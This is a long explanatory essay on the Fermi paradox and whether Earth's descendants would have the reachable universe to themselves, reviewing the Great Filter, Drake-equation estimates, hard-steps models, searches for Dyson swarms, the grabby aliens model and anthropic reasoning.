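If no other expanding civilisation is in range, only the contest between groups on Earth affects who settles the reachable universe. Other planets could still have life, since bacteria around every other star wouldn't change the outcome. The view depends on how often dead matter develops into a civilisation that spreads, and the main evidence is that nothing we can see looks engineered.

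### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson set out a path from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe:

1. A suitable star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
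8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

As far as we can tell, nothing around the roughly 10²² stars in the visible universe has completed all nine steps, so at least one of them must be very improbable. The Great Filter is their combined improbability, which can come from several obstacles. If eleven obstacles each stopped 99 out of 100 candidates, only one candidate in 10²² would get past them all.

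Perhaps civilisations are common but stay at home. Hanson replies that this would have to be true of nearly all of them, and of nearly every group within them, because a few determined colonists would be enough. Bostrom adds, in *Where Are They?* (2008), that a civilisation could change its mind after 50,000 years, which is too short a delay to matter. Disasters face the same difficulty. Asteroids might destroy many civilisations, but some would get lucky. A late filter would have to be something that almost every advanced civilisation runs into and almost none survives, such as a weapon that everyone eventually discovers. (Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes a superintelligent AI with destructive goals, though such a machine might itself expand.)

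If the filter is behind us, we have already been lucky and may have a large future. If it is ahead, we will probably fail like everyone else. The easier it was to get this far, the worse our prospects look. A filter ahead of us would also leave the reachable universe free of aliens, but then Earth probably wouldn't settle it either. So anyone who expects agents from Earth to shape all of it must think most of the filter is behind us.

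This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life arose independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have arisen on millions of planets across the Galaxy, and its origin can't be the filter. Suppose you put a 60 percent chance on the filter being the origin of life, 30 percent on a later step in our past and 10 percent on something still to come. Independent microbes on Mars would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter lies ahead to 25 percent. Vertebrate fossils would be far worse news, because they would rule out nearly all the past steps as well. If the microbes were related to life on Earth, having travelled from one planet to the other, we would learn very little about how easily life begins.

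### The Drake equation

The usual way to estimate how many civilisations share our Galaxy is the Drake equation:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations we could detect at any one time. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) gave each factor a range of plausible values.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
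| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets for each such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets where life arises | almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent species we could detect | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Most people who use the equation choose one value for each factor and multiply, treating guesses as facts. The median values from these ranges give about 2,000 civilisations. With 2,000 expected, the chance of an otherwise empty galaxy would be practically zero, and the silence would be a real paradox.

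A simpler example with two unknowns shows what goes wrong. Suppose a galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets. We don't know the chance that life arises on one of them, or the chance that life leads to a civilisation. For each, we consider 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion equally likely. Taking the middle value for both gives one civilisation per million planets, or 10,000 in the galaxy. These are the expected numbers for all nine combinations:

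| | Civilisation: 1 in 10 | Civilisation: 1 in 1,000 | Civilisation: 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Life: 1 in 10** | 100 million | 1 million | 1 |
| **Life: 1 in 1,000** | 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| **Life: 1 in a billion** | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

If the expected number of civilisations is m, the chance of finding none is e^(−m). That is 37 percent when m is 1, about 99 percent when it is 0.01, and practically zero when it is 10,000 or more. Averaged over the nine cells, the chance of an empty galaxy is 41 percent, even though the average number of civilisations is over 11 million. The average is so high because a few of the cells have very large expected numbers.

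The chance of an empty galaxy depends heavily on how improbable the least certain factor could be. If the lowest value were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a billion, that chance would be only 4 percent.

For Sandberg and colleagues that factor is the origin of life. They write it as f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt), where λ is the rate at which life begins in a given volume of suitable material, V is that volume and t is the time available. To show how small λ could be, they compare the origin of life with protein folding. A protein that had to find its shape by trying arrangements at random would need vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected the ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began. Sandberg and colleagues therefore give the expected number of origins per planet (λVt) a median of one, with a standard deviation of 50 orders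 of magnitude.

With these ranges, the average number of civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The paper counts us as alone if the expected number is below one. The table shows how the evidence changes the probabilities.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None, using the spread of published guesses | 30% | 10% |
| None, using their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
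| No civilisations found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No engineered galaxies among 100,000 | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is based on the assumption that civilisations able to settle the Galaxy would have done so, which people who expect quiet civilisations deny. The row on engineered galaxies is based on a 50 percent chance that such engineering is possible and, if it is, on 1 percent of civilisations achieving it.

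The figures for the observable universe depend heavily on the range assumed for the origin of life. By a rough calculation, the 38 percent would fall to about 10 percent if the standard deviation were ten orders of magnitude instead of 50, and to about 1 percent if it were five. Sandberg and colleagues can reasonably reply that nobody knows enough chemistry to justify such a narrow range. But then the figure mostly reflects our ignorance, and the discovery of a convincing laboratory route to life could suddenly change it. They do show that an empty universe shouldn't surprise us.

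Their result also makes the silence less ominous. Taking the evidence into account lowers their median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of two at most. The silence mainly suggests that life is rare, because the estimate for the origin of life had the most room to fall. This would no longer hold if we knew the values for the past steps to within about seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty, so Bostrom's worry about Mars still applies.

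### The hard-steps law

Earth's history provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. Evolution and the burning of a star have little to do with each other, so intelligence could easily take far less or far more time than that to evolve on a typical planet. If it usually took far less, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took far more, almost every planet would become uninhabitable first, but observers could exist only on the lucky exceptions, where they would see, as we do, that evolution had finished just in time. From this observer selection effect, Carter concluded that our evolution had involved one or more *hard steps*, transitions that usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

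Suppose a hard step has a constant chance λ of happening each year. The chance that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

Now suppose two hard steps must happen in order, with rates λ₁ and λ₂ and waiting times t₁ and t₂. Over periods much shorter than the expected waits, every pair of waiting times is about equally likely, with a probability density of λ₁λ₂. Both steps finish in time if t₁ + t₂ is at most t. On a graph, these pairs fill a right-angled triangle with two sides of length t and an area of t²/2, so the chance is about λ₁λ₂t²/2. With three steps the triangle becomes a pyramid of volume t³/6. For n steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is approximately

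P = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ/n!

The chance therefore grows as tⁿ. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

The formula also implies that on the rare planets that succeed, every hard step takes about equally long on average, however hard it is. Hanson illustrates this with five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. In the rare cases where someone opens all five within an hour, the last two take an average of 0.24 hours each, even though one is ten times as hard as the other. The average time left over is also 0.24 hours.

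If all n steps are hard and the planet is habitable for a time T, the average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). Earth will probably become too hot for complex life in about a billion years, ending a habitable period of about 5 billion years, which suggests roughly four hard steps. Carter first proposed only one or two because he expected Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily.

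The reachable universe could contain many civilisations even if evolving one takes four hard steps. Suppose each step takes 50 billion years on average, ten times as long as the planet stays habitable. The formula then gives a chance of about 4 in a million per planet. If only one star in a hundred in the reachable universe had a suitable planet, there would still be about 40 trillion civilisations. To bring the expected number below one, each step would have to take more than 100 trillion years on average. The timing of our evolution suggests that some steps were hard, but the view that nobody else is within reach requires them to be extremely hard.

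### How hard were they?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how rare intelligent life is from the fossil record. They chose four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they considered expected waiting times from about five minutes to 10 billion billion years, and initially treated every order of magnitude as equally likely. They then updated those probabilities using the dates of the transitions on Earth, and corrected for the fact that observers could only arise on a planet where all four had happened.

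| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all four in time | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10¹² | 21% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10¹² to 1 in 10²⁴ | 32% | 10% |
| Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | 29% | 89% |

The reachable universe has at most 10²³ stars, so the last row means that we almost certainly have it to ourselves.

The fossil dates can't provide this much certainty on their own. They are good evidence against very easy transitions, which would have happened sooner, but they fit an expected wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a billion billion. The probability of the extreme cases therefore depends on the upper limit set for the expected wait. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this limit arbitrary, but say it would have to be unrealistically low to change the conclusion. With three transitions, even a limit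 of 40 billion years would leave only a 10 percent probability that a planet like ours has more than a one in ten chance of producing intelligence.

The 89 percent in the last row falls to 32 percent if only the origin of life and intelligence count as transitions. The result also assumes that our own existence is no evidence that observers are common, which some theories of observer selection reject. It is not independent support for *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, since Sandberg and Drexler worked on both papers and both papers rely on the comparison with protein folding.

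Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that any of the steps were hard. Carter could think of no reason why intelligence would have appeared so late on Earth if it usually evolves quickly, so he rejected the idea that it does. Mills and colleagues suggest that conditions on Earth weren't suitable earlier. For example, animals like us need plenty of oxygen, and the air has contained enough for humans only for about the last 800 million years. If each step happened soon after conditions allowed it, we evolved late mainly because geological change is slow, and chance played little part.

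They also question the other main sign of a hard step, that it happened only once. A transition may seem unique because the other lineages that made it died out. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired chloroplasts, the parts that carry out photosynthesis, only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If this lineage had arisen a billion years ago and then died out, we would probably never have known about it.

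The first success can also prevent a second. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life couldn't start again in the same way, even if it had started easily the first time. Established organisms may also have eaten or outcompeted any newcomers.

Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. Their explanation of the late arrival works best if a planet like Earth reliably becomes rich in oxygen after a few billion years. If that also takes luck, there is still a hard step, but it is geological rather than biological. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for late oxygen in a simplified model, they still found a probability of more than 60 percent that the chance was below 1 in 10¹², though this again depends on their upper limit.

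Mills and colleagues weaken the argument from timing, since the dates no longer require any hard steps. But the Great Filter requires only one sufficiently improbable step, and they haven't shown that every step was easy, only that each could have been. The origin of life remains the best candidate for an improbable step because we know so little about how it happened.

### Searches for engineered galaxies

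Astronomers can also look for large-scale engineering directly. A civilisation that captures starlight with Dyson swarms has to radiate the energy away, mostly as infrared heat. If it used a large share of its galaxy's light, the galaxy would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for civilisations turning starlight into heat in about 100,000 galaxies observed by the WISE space telescope. They found no galaxy where a civilisation could be converting more than 85 percent of the starlight, and only 50 where the figure could be above 50 percent. The infrared glow of those 50 is probably natural, because dust around young stars also absorbs light and glows in infrared. Dust is the main reason the search could not set tighter limits.

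The latest search covers fewer galaxies than earlier ones but examines each more precisely. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. They tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that used as little as 4 or 5 percent of the starlight. They could explain the light from all 129 real galaxies without a swarm. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their starlight.

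That limit is about as tight as a sample of this size allows. If 2.3 percent of galaxies had such swarms and the method never missed one, a random sample of 129 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time. The limit also assumes that the galaxies are independent of one another. If civilisations spread from one galaxy to the next, engineered galaxies would cluster, and finding none nearby would tell us less about distant regions.

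Curtis and colleagues also describe two larger searches. In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for galaxies entirely enclosed behind a cold screen and found none among about 3 million, but his search would miss a civilisation that left some stars uncovered. Huang and colleagues (2026) reported that swarms cover less than 3 percent of the starlight in about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that this limit is based on an assumed typical galaxy, not on measurements of each one, and that it excludes the galaxies whose infrared light looks most like waste heat.

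Radio searches have found nothing at this scale either. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies has civilisations that emit radio waves with the power of a whole galaxy. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports no signals from 1,317 galaxies, with a limit of around 10²² watts per transmitter, tens of thousands of times less than the Sun's output. Radio searches would miss a civilisation that used an entire galaxy without broadcasting.

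Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for much smaller projects. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues searched about 5 million objects for partial Dyson swarms and found seven candidates, all small, dim stars with more infrared light than the team could easily explain. Brightness measurements alone can't show that the cause is artificial in any of the seven. The team's earlier study of more than 100 million stars found that at most about one in 100,000 has a swarm of the kinds easiest to detect. Radio surveys of nearby stars are less sensitive to modest civilisations. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) could typically detect only steady transmitters of about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts or more, about 80 times the power usually attributed to a civilisation that uses the resources of a whole planet.

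These searches are good evidence that hardly any nearby galaxy has a civilisation using most of its starlight. They can't rule out a civilisation that uses 1 percent. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) interprets the same results as a sign that powerful civilisations usually concentrate in one place instead of spreading out. We also see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, so a civilisation that began to expand there 900 million years ago would still be invisible to us.

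## The view that expanding civilisations are on their way

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, although we see none of them. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Their main evidence is that humans seem to have appeared very early in the universe's history. They explain this by arguing that anyone who arrives much later finds the space already occupied.

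The model's "grabby" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and lose territory only to one another. No civilisation like ours can arise in their territory and see no sign of them.

### Why humans look early

About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest last around 2,000 times as long. Only about 8 percent of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far. If planets around small stars can support advanced life, most of the habitable time in the universe is still to come.

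The hard-steps law makes us look earlier still, because the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years, ten times as long as Earth, is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Only about one in two million of the civilisations on such planets would appear in the first 4.5 billion years, roughly the time we took.

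To find out how early we are, Hanson and colleagues calculate the rate at which civilisations appear at each date t, if none of them gets in another's way:

α(t) ∝ ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ · ρ(b) · S(t − b) db

Here b is the date when a star forms, ρ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form at that date, and S(t − b) is the share of planets that stay habitable at least until age t − b. The first factor comes from the hard-steps law.

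| Hard steps | Longest time a planet stays habitable | Share of civilisations that arrive before today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 11% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 13% |
| 2 or more | over a trillion years | under 1% |

Being in the first tenth is only mildly surprising. The puzzle becomes serious if planets can stay habitable for hundreds of billions of years or more.

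A deadline would explain why we seem to have arrived so early. If expanding civilisations fill the universe within the next few billion years, no unclaimed planets will be left for others to arise on a trillion years from now, even if planets are still habitable then. Our arrival time is not unusual if we compare ourselves only with civilisations that arise before the deadline.

### The three parameters

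In the model, the chance that an expanding civilisation has arisen in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another civilisation has already taken the region. Each civilisation then expands at speed s until it meets a neighbour.

| Parameter | What it determines | Observation that fixes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-step power, n | How steeply the birth rate rises | Timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
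| Rate constant, k | When the births happen | Today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Within a factor of about two |
| Expansion speed, s | How far apart civilisations are | No alien territory in the sky | Over half the speed of light |

The estimate of n uses two intervals. The time Earth has left again suggests about four hard steps, while the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggests twelve by the same rule. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value because these figures are far apart and the power for a whole galaxy can differ from the power for one planet.

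To estimate k, they assume that our date is typical of the dates at which expanding civilisations begin, so that we are equally likely to be at any percentile of that distribution. This requires only that humans have some chance of expanding within about ten million years, not that we will. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

They then simulate the model by scattering possible births at random through a box of space and time, with more of them at later dates. Starting with the earliest, they delete every birth that falls inside territory another civilisation has already reached. The pattern of the remaining births depends only on n. Changing k stretches or compresses the whole history, and halving the speed halves the distances between civilisations.

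### Why we wouldn't see them coming

Suppose a civilisation began expanding t years ago at a fraction s of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, we can see it if it started within t light years of us, and it has already reached us if it started within s × t light years. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, the civilisation would be visible but not yet here from a share 1 − s³ of the starting points whose light has reached us. If it had started at any of the others, we would not be here to see it.

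The expansion of space doesn't change this share if the settlers keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies around them, because it slows their progress and light's in the same proportion. The warning times in the table also leave out expansion, and including it would change them.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Visible but not yet here | Warning from 1 billion light years away |
|---|---|---|
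| 50% | 88% | 1 billion years |
| 75% | 58% | 330 million years |
| 90% | 27% | 110 million years |
| 99% | 3% | 10 million years |

A civilisation's frontier moving at 99 percent of light speed follows so closely behind its own light that almost nobody sees it before it arrives. An empty sky is therefore only weak evidence against fast expanders, though it is strong evidence against slow ones. In the simulations, any visible territory usually looks much larger than the full Moon, so astronomers could hardly have missed it. Hanson and colleagues conclude that speeds below about a third of light speed are very unlikely.

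That conclusion holds only if we would recognise an expanding civilisation's territory when we saw it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that every such civilisation becomes conspicuous. Hanson and colleagues also consider the possibility of inconspicuous expansion. If the changes these civilisations make are too subtle for us to have noticed, but we would know if we were living inside their territory, their model loses only its estimate of expansion speed. Slower-expanding civilisations could then be all over the sky, and astronomers might find their borders as long, faint circular arcs.

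### How much is already taken

The results suggest that there is about one expanding civilisation per million galaxies, and that each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million of them. Most of these galaxies are small, and the Milky Way counts as about 1,000 average ones. By the same counts, even the largest of these territories would be less than a thousandth of the reachable universe.

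The estimated date of the first meeting depends on the assumed number of hard steps and speed of expansion. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years from now. With twelve hard steps and three-quarters of light speed, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 billion. Durham University's *Scientists model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) summarises this as roughly a billion years.

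The physicist S. Jay Olson had already worked out how to calculate the share of space that expanding civilisations control. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) gives his 2015 formula for the share that is still free at time t:

g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) · V(t′, t) dt′], taken from 0 to t

In this formula, f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear per unit of volume at time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilisation appearing at t′ can reach by time t. The integral is the expected number, m, of civilisations that could have reached a typical point by time t. The chance that none has arrived is e^(−m), just as for the empty galaxy in the Drake equation. If all civilisations expand at the same speed, those that appear inside territory already taken don't affect the result, because the earlier civilisation reaches any point before they do.

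If m is 0.6 today, other civilisations hold 45 percent of the universe. With six hard steps, and with the simplified expansion of space that Hanson and colleagues use, m grows as the seventh power of time. In another 2.8 billion years the universe will be a fifth older, m will be about 2.1, and other civilisations will hold 88 percent. The period when a civilisation can arise in space that no other civilisation holds is therefore already ending.

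Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, similarly concluded that expanding civilisations could fill a substantial part of the universe without our seeing any of them beyond the Milky Way. He calls this an "extragalactic Fermi paradox".

Hanson and colleagues follow Olson in using today's date to estimate how often expanders appear and the empty sky to estimate their speed. But Olson doesn't use the hard-steps law, and he doesn't find humanity to be nearly as early. In his *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), humanity would arrive only slightly before the average civilisation at our stage in a universe without expanders. So his model shows what the universe would look like if expanders exist, but gives little reason to believe they do. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*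 (2015) says the modelling is consistent with there being none. It also says that the appearance rate is a rough approximation and that real civilisations may not all behave alike, though the conclusions changed little under quite different appearance rates.

Olson's framework can also include several expansion strategies, competition between them, and delays before settlers finish using a region. Hanson and colleagues left out these details to get a model with only three unknowns, all of which they can estimate from data.

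### What quiet civilisations would imply for us

Some civilisations never expand. Suppose one in every R civilisations that start out quiet eventually expands. The model fixes the number of expanding civilisations, so a higher R means more quiet ones for us to find. It also means a smaller chance that ours will expand, if we are typical.

Hanson and colleagues assume six hard steps and civilisations that last a million years, and calculate how high R must be before we should expect even one other civilisation of this kind.

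| Where the other civilisation is | R must exceed | Chance that a typical civilisation expands |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, active at a time we could now see | 1,000 | under 0.1% |
| In our Galaxy, at any time up to now | 10,000 | under 0.01% |
| In our Galaxy and active now | 10 million | under 0.00001% |

These figures assume expansion at the speed of light. At half that speed, the required ratios are four to eight times lower, which hardly changes the conclusion.

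Finding a signal from elsewhere in the Galaxy would therefore bode badly for us. The median answer in a Twitter poll by one of the authors was an R of about 2.5, which would give us a 40 percent chance of expanding. It would also make us almost certainly the only civilisation that has ever existed in the Milky Way. A high R needn't mean that most civilisations die, since they could choose to stay at home. But Hanson and colleagues think that in many of the futures where we don't expand, it is because we have gone extinct or become permanently limited.

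### Planets around small stars

The simplest objection to the model is that small stars may have no habitable planets. A planet has to orbit such a star closely to stay warm. One side may then always face the star, and flares could strip away the atmosphere. Small stars may also give too little of the ultraviolet light that early life needed. If planets like this never produce civilisations, it doesn't matter that they last for trillions of years.

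Hanson and colleagues reply that humans would look early unless small stars were almost completely barren. When they gave heavier stars a strong advantage in the calculation, humans still looked early, because a few long-lived planets can produce most of the civilisations. They also point out that the usual worries about small stars depend on the assumption that life has to develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where flares and a thin atmosphere would matter less.

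This shows that the objection isn't decisive, but nobody has found life on any such planet. The argument from earliness also depends on hard steps. If each step instead happens soon after conditions allow it, as Mills and colleagues propose, civilisations could appear a few billion years after their planets form. A planet's remaining trillion years would then add very little to the chance of a civilisation appearing there, and we wouldn't be early.

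### Reasoning from our own existence

Even someone who accepts all the astronomy has to decide what our own existence is evidence for. There are two main rules.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some *reference class*, the group we count ourselves among. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who might exist. The second assumption makes a universe with more observers like us more probable, because there are more observers we could be.

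Suppose a coin toss decides whether the universe contains one civilisation like ours or 100. Under self-indication, the universe with 100 is 100 times as likely as the universe with one. Under self-sampling, the two remain equally likely, because at least one such civilisation exists either way and everyone in the reference class is like us.

Now suppose that both possible universes contain ten civilisations like ours. In one, another 990 arise much later around small stars. In the other, expanding civilisations take those planets first. Self-indication leaves the odds even, because there are ten places we could be in each universe. Self-sampling, with civilisations at our stage as the reference class, makes the universe with expanding civilisations 100 times as likely as the other, because civilisations like ours make up all of the class there and only 1 percent of it in the other. Hanson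 and colleagues' argument from earliness has this form.

The result also depends on who belongs to the reference class. If it includes members of expanding civilisations, who might outnumber everyone else, a universe full of them would make observers like us less typical.

### Finnveden's estimate under self-indication

Self-indication gives a reason to expect expanding civilisations even if our earliness needs no explanation. Lukas Finnveden illustrates this in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) with an observable universe of 10²² stars. If a civilisation arises once per 10¹⁰ stars, there should be a trillion of them, and one would almost certainly have reached us. If one arises per 10²⁰ stars, there should be about 100, and it isn't strange that none has reached us. If one arises per 10³⁰ stars, we are almost certainly alone. The absence of visitors rules out the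 first case but hardly helps us choose between the other two. Self-indication favours the second over the third because it has 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations like ours.

In the full calculation, Finnveden assumes that probes travel at 80 percent of light speed and regularly stop to accelerate again. He estimates that N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets are placed so that a civilisation from one of them could have reached us by now. If a share f of planets produces such civilisations, the chance that none has come is (1 − f)ᴺ, or very nearly e^(−fN). Self-indication multiplies this by f, so each order of magnitude for f ends up with a weight proportional to

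f · e^(−fN).

This is highest at f = 1/N, where the expected number of civilisations that would have reached us by now is one. Self-indication raises the estimate of f, and the absence of visitors limits how high it can go. Finnveden's median for f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one expanding civilisation per 26 quadrillion Earth-like planets.

He then simulated how civilisations would spread from the Big Bang onwards, assuming that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. At the median, probes from Earth arrive first in only 0.5 percent of the space they could reach, and other civilisations have already taken the rest. The average over all values of f is about 5 percent, because Earth gets much more in the cases where life is rare.

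If nothing ever left Earth, other civilisations would eventually take much of Earth's 5 percent. The figure is 64 percent of that share in the detailed results and around 70 percent in the summary. At 64 percent, about 98 percent of the space within our reach would go to others.

These results depend less on the assumptions than they appear to. If all probes were ten times slower, only a thousandth as many planets could have sent visitors to us, so civilisations could be a thousand times as common without any having reached us. But our probes would also reach only a thousandth of the volume, so our share would stay the same. In the variations Finnveden tried, others would eventually have taken between about 50 and 80 percent of Earth's share. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether travel between galaxies is possible.

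Finnveden prefers *anthropic decision theory*, which changes how much each possibility counts in a decision without changing its probability. If there are a million exact copies of us, they will all choose as we do, so the choice matters a million times as much. People who care about the total amount of good in the universe should therefore act as if self-indication were true.

### Cook's comparison

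In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook applies both rules to the same evidence: when we exist in the universe's history, how long Earth has been habitable and will remain so, and the fact that we see no expanding civilisations. Cook used three sets of starting assumptions about how easily civilisations arise. In the middle set, the expected number is about one civilisation per observable universe.

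| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | Life easier | Middle | Life harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Self-sampling among civilisations at our stage | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Self-sampling among all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice of rule matters far more than the starting assumptions. In the kind of universe that self-indication favours, about 7,000 expanding civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe. They already control 22 percent of it, and a civilisation expanding from Earth would end up with about 0.1 percent of our future light cone. We would probably first see others in about 1.5 billion years.

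Self-indication also lowers the estimated chance that we will expand. Expanding civilisations take places where civilisations like ours could have arisen, so self-indication favours universes in which few civilisations expand. Hanson and colleagues note that self-indication weights each value of R in proportion to R. In the universe just described, only about 2.5 percent of civilisations at our stage go on to expand.

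The self-sampling rows are a bigger problem for Hanson and colleagues, because Cook uses the same rule and usually finds that we are alone. Under that rule, our early arrival needs an explanation, but a deadline is only one possibility. We would also be typical if planets around small stars were barren.

Cook thinks the earlier paper wrongly switches reference classes. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by, in effect, comparing us with civilisations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, but they argue that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets. Within the first group, six hard steps is reasonable, but we aren't especially early, because stars will stop forming and nearly all such civilisations will have appeared within about 50 billion years. Within the second group, our arrival on a short-lived planet is strong evidence against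 there being both many hard steps and many long-lived planets.

Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this only repeats his own point. His point was that either the number of hard steps or the lifetime of planets has to be low unless there is a deadline. He added that Cook's starting assumptions already favour low values of both. Cook's median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. In a comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook conceded that his assumptions about hard steps had been naive, but maintained that switching reference classes was an error.

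Hanson is right that a deadline would explain our arrival time, but there are other explanations, and a deadline doesn't explain why we aren't on a planet orbiting a small star. Small stars are so numerous that if their planets were as suitable as ours, we should expect to be on one of them even if the universe were about to fill up. Hanson accepts that our not being on one favours the view that habitable planets are short-lived. By his figures, this effect could be as large as a factor of about 60, though he considers it weak compared with the effect that a deadline removes.

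Cook also considered the case where some planets are certain to stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. With broad starting assumptions, self-sampling then gives a 59 percent chance that we are alone. The chance falls to 40 percent if we assume only that we aren't living inside somebody's territory, and allow that we may have overlooked expanders elsewhere. So habitable planets around small stars would leave the odds close to even under self-sampling. They would barely matter under self-indication, which makes other expanders almost certain either way.

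## The view that others exist but do not visibly expand

Aliens could be common but unseen if they stopped growing, died out early, stayed at home or spread too faintly for us to notice. A *quiet civilisation* is one that doesn't visibly expand when observed from afar. If all the others stay small, Earth's descendants could have the reachable universe to themselves, unless whatever kept the others small limits them too. In some proposals, though, aliens already control large regions but leave them looking natural.

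### Growth that ends

In Hart's argument, aliens fill the Galaxy because each colony founds more colonies. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, object that such exponential growth may not last. Human populations that grow exponentially often use up their resources, and some have collapsed. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, grow slowly.

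If aliens face the same limits, the lack of evidence for them shows only that no fast-growing civilisation has lasted in our part of the Galaxy. There could still be slow-growing ones that haven't reached us, or the remains of one that filled the Galaxy and then collapsed. Haqq-Misra and Baum therefore favour searching the Solar System for small probes, which a slow-growing civilisation would have the resources to send and a collapsed one could have left behind.

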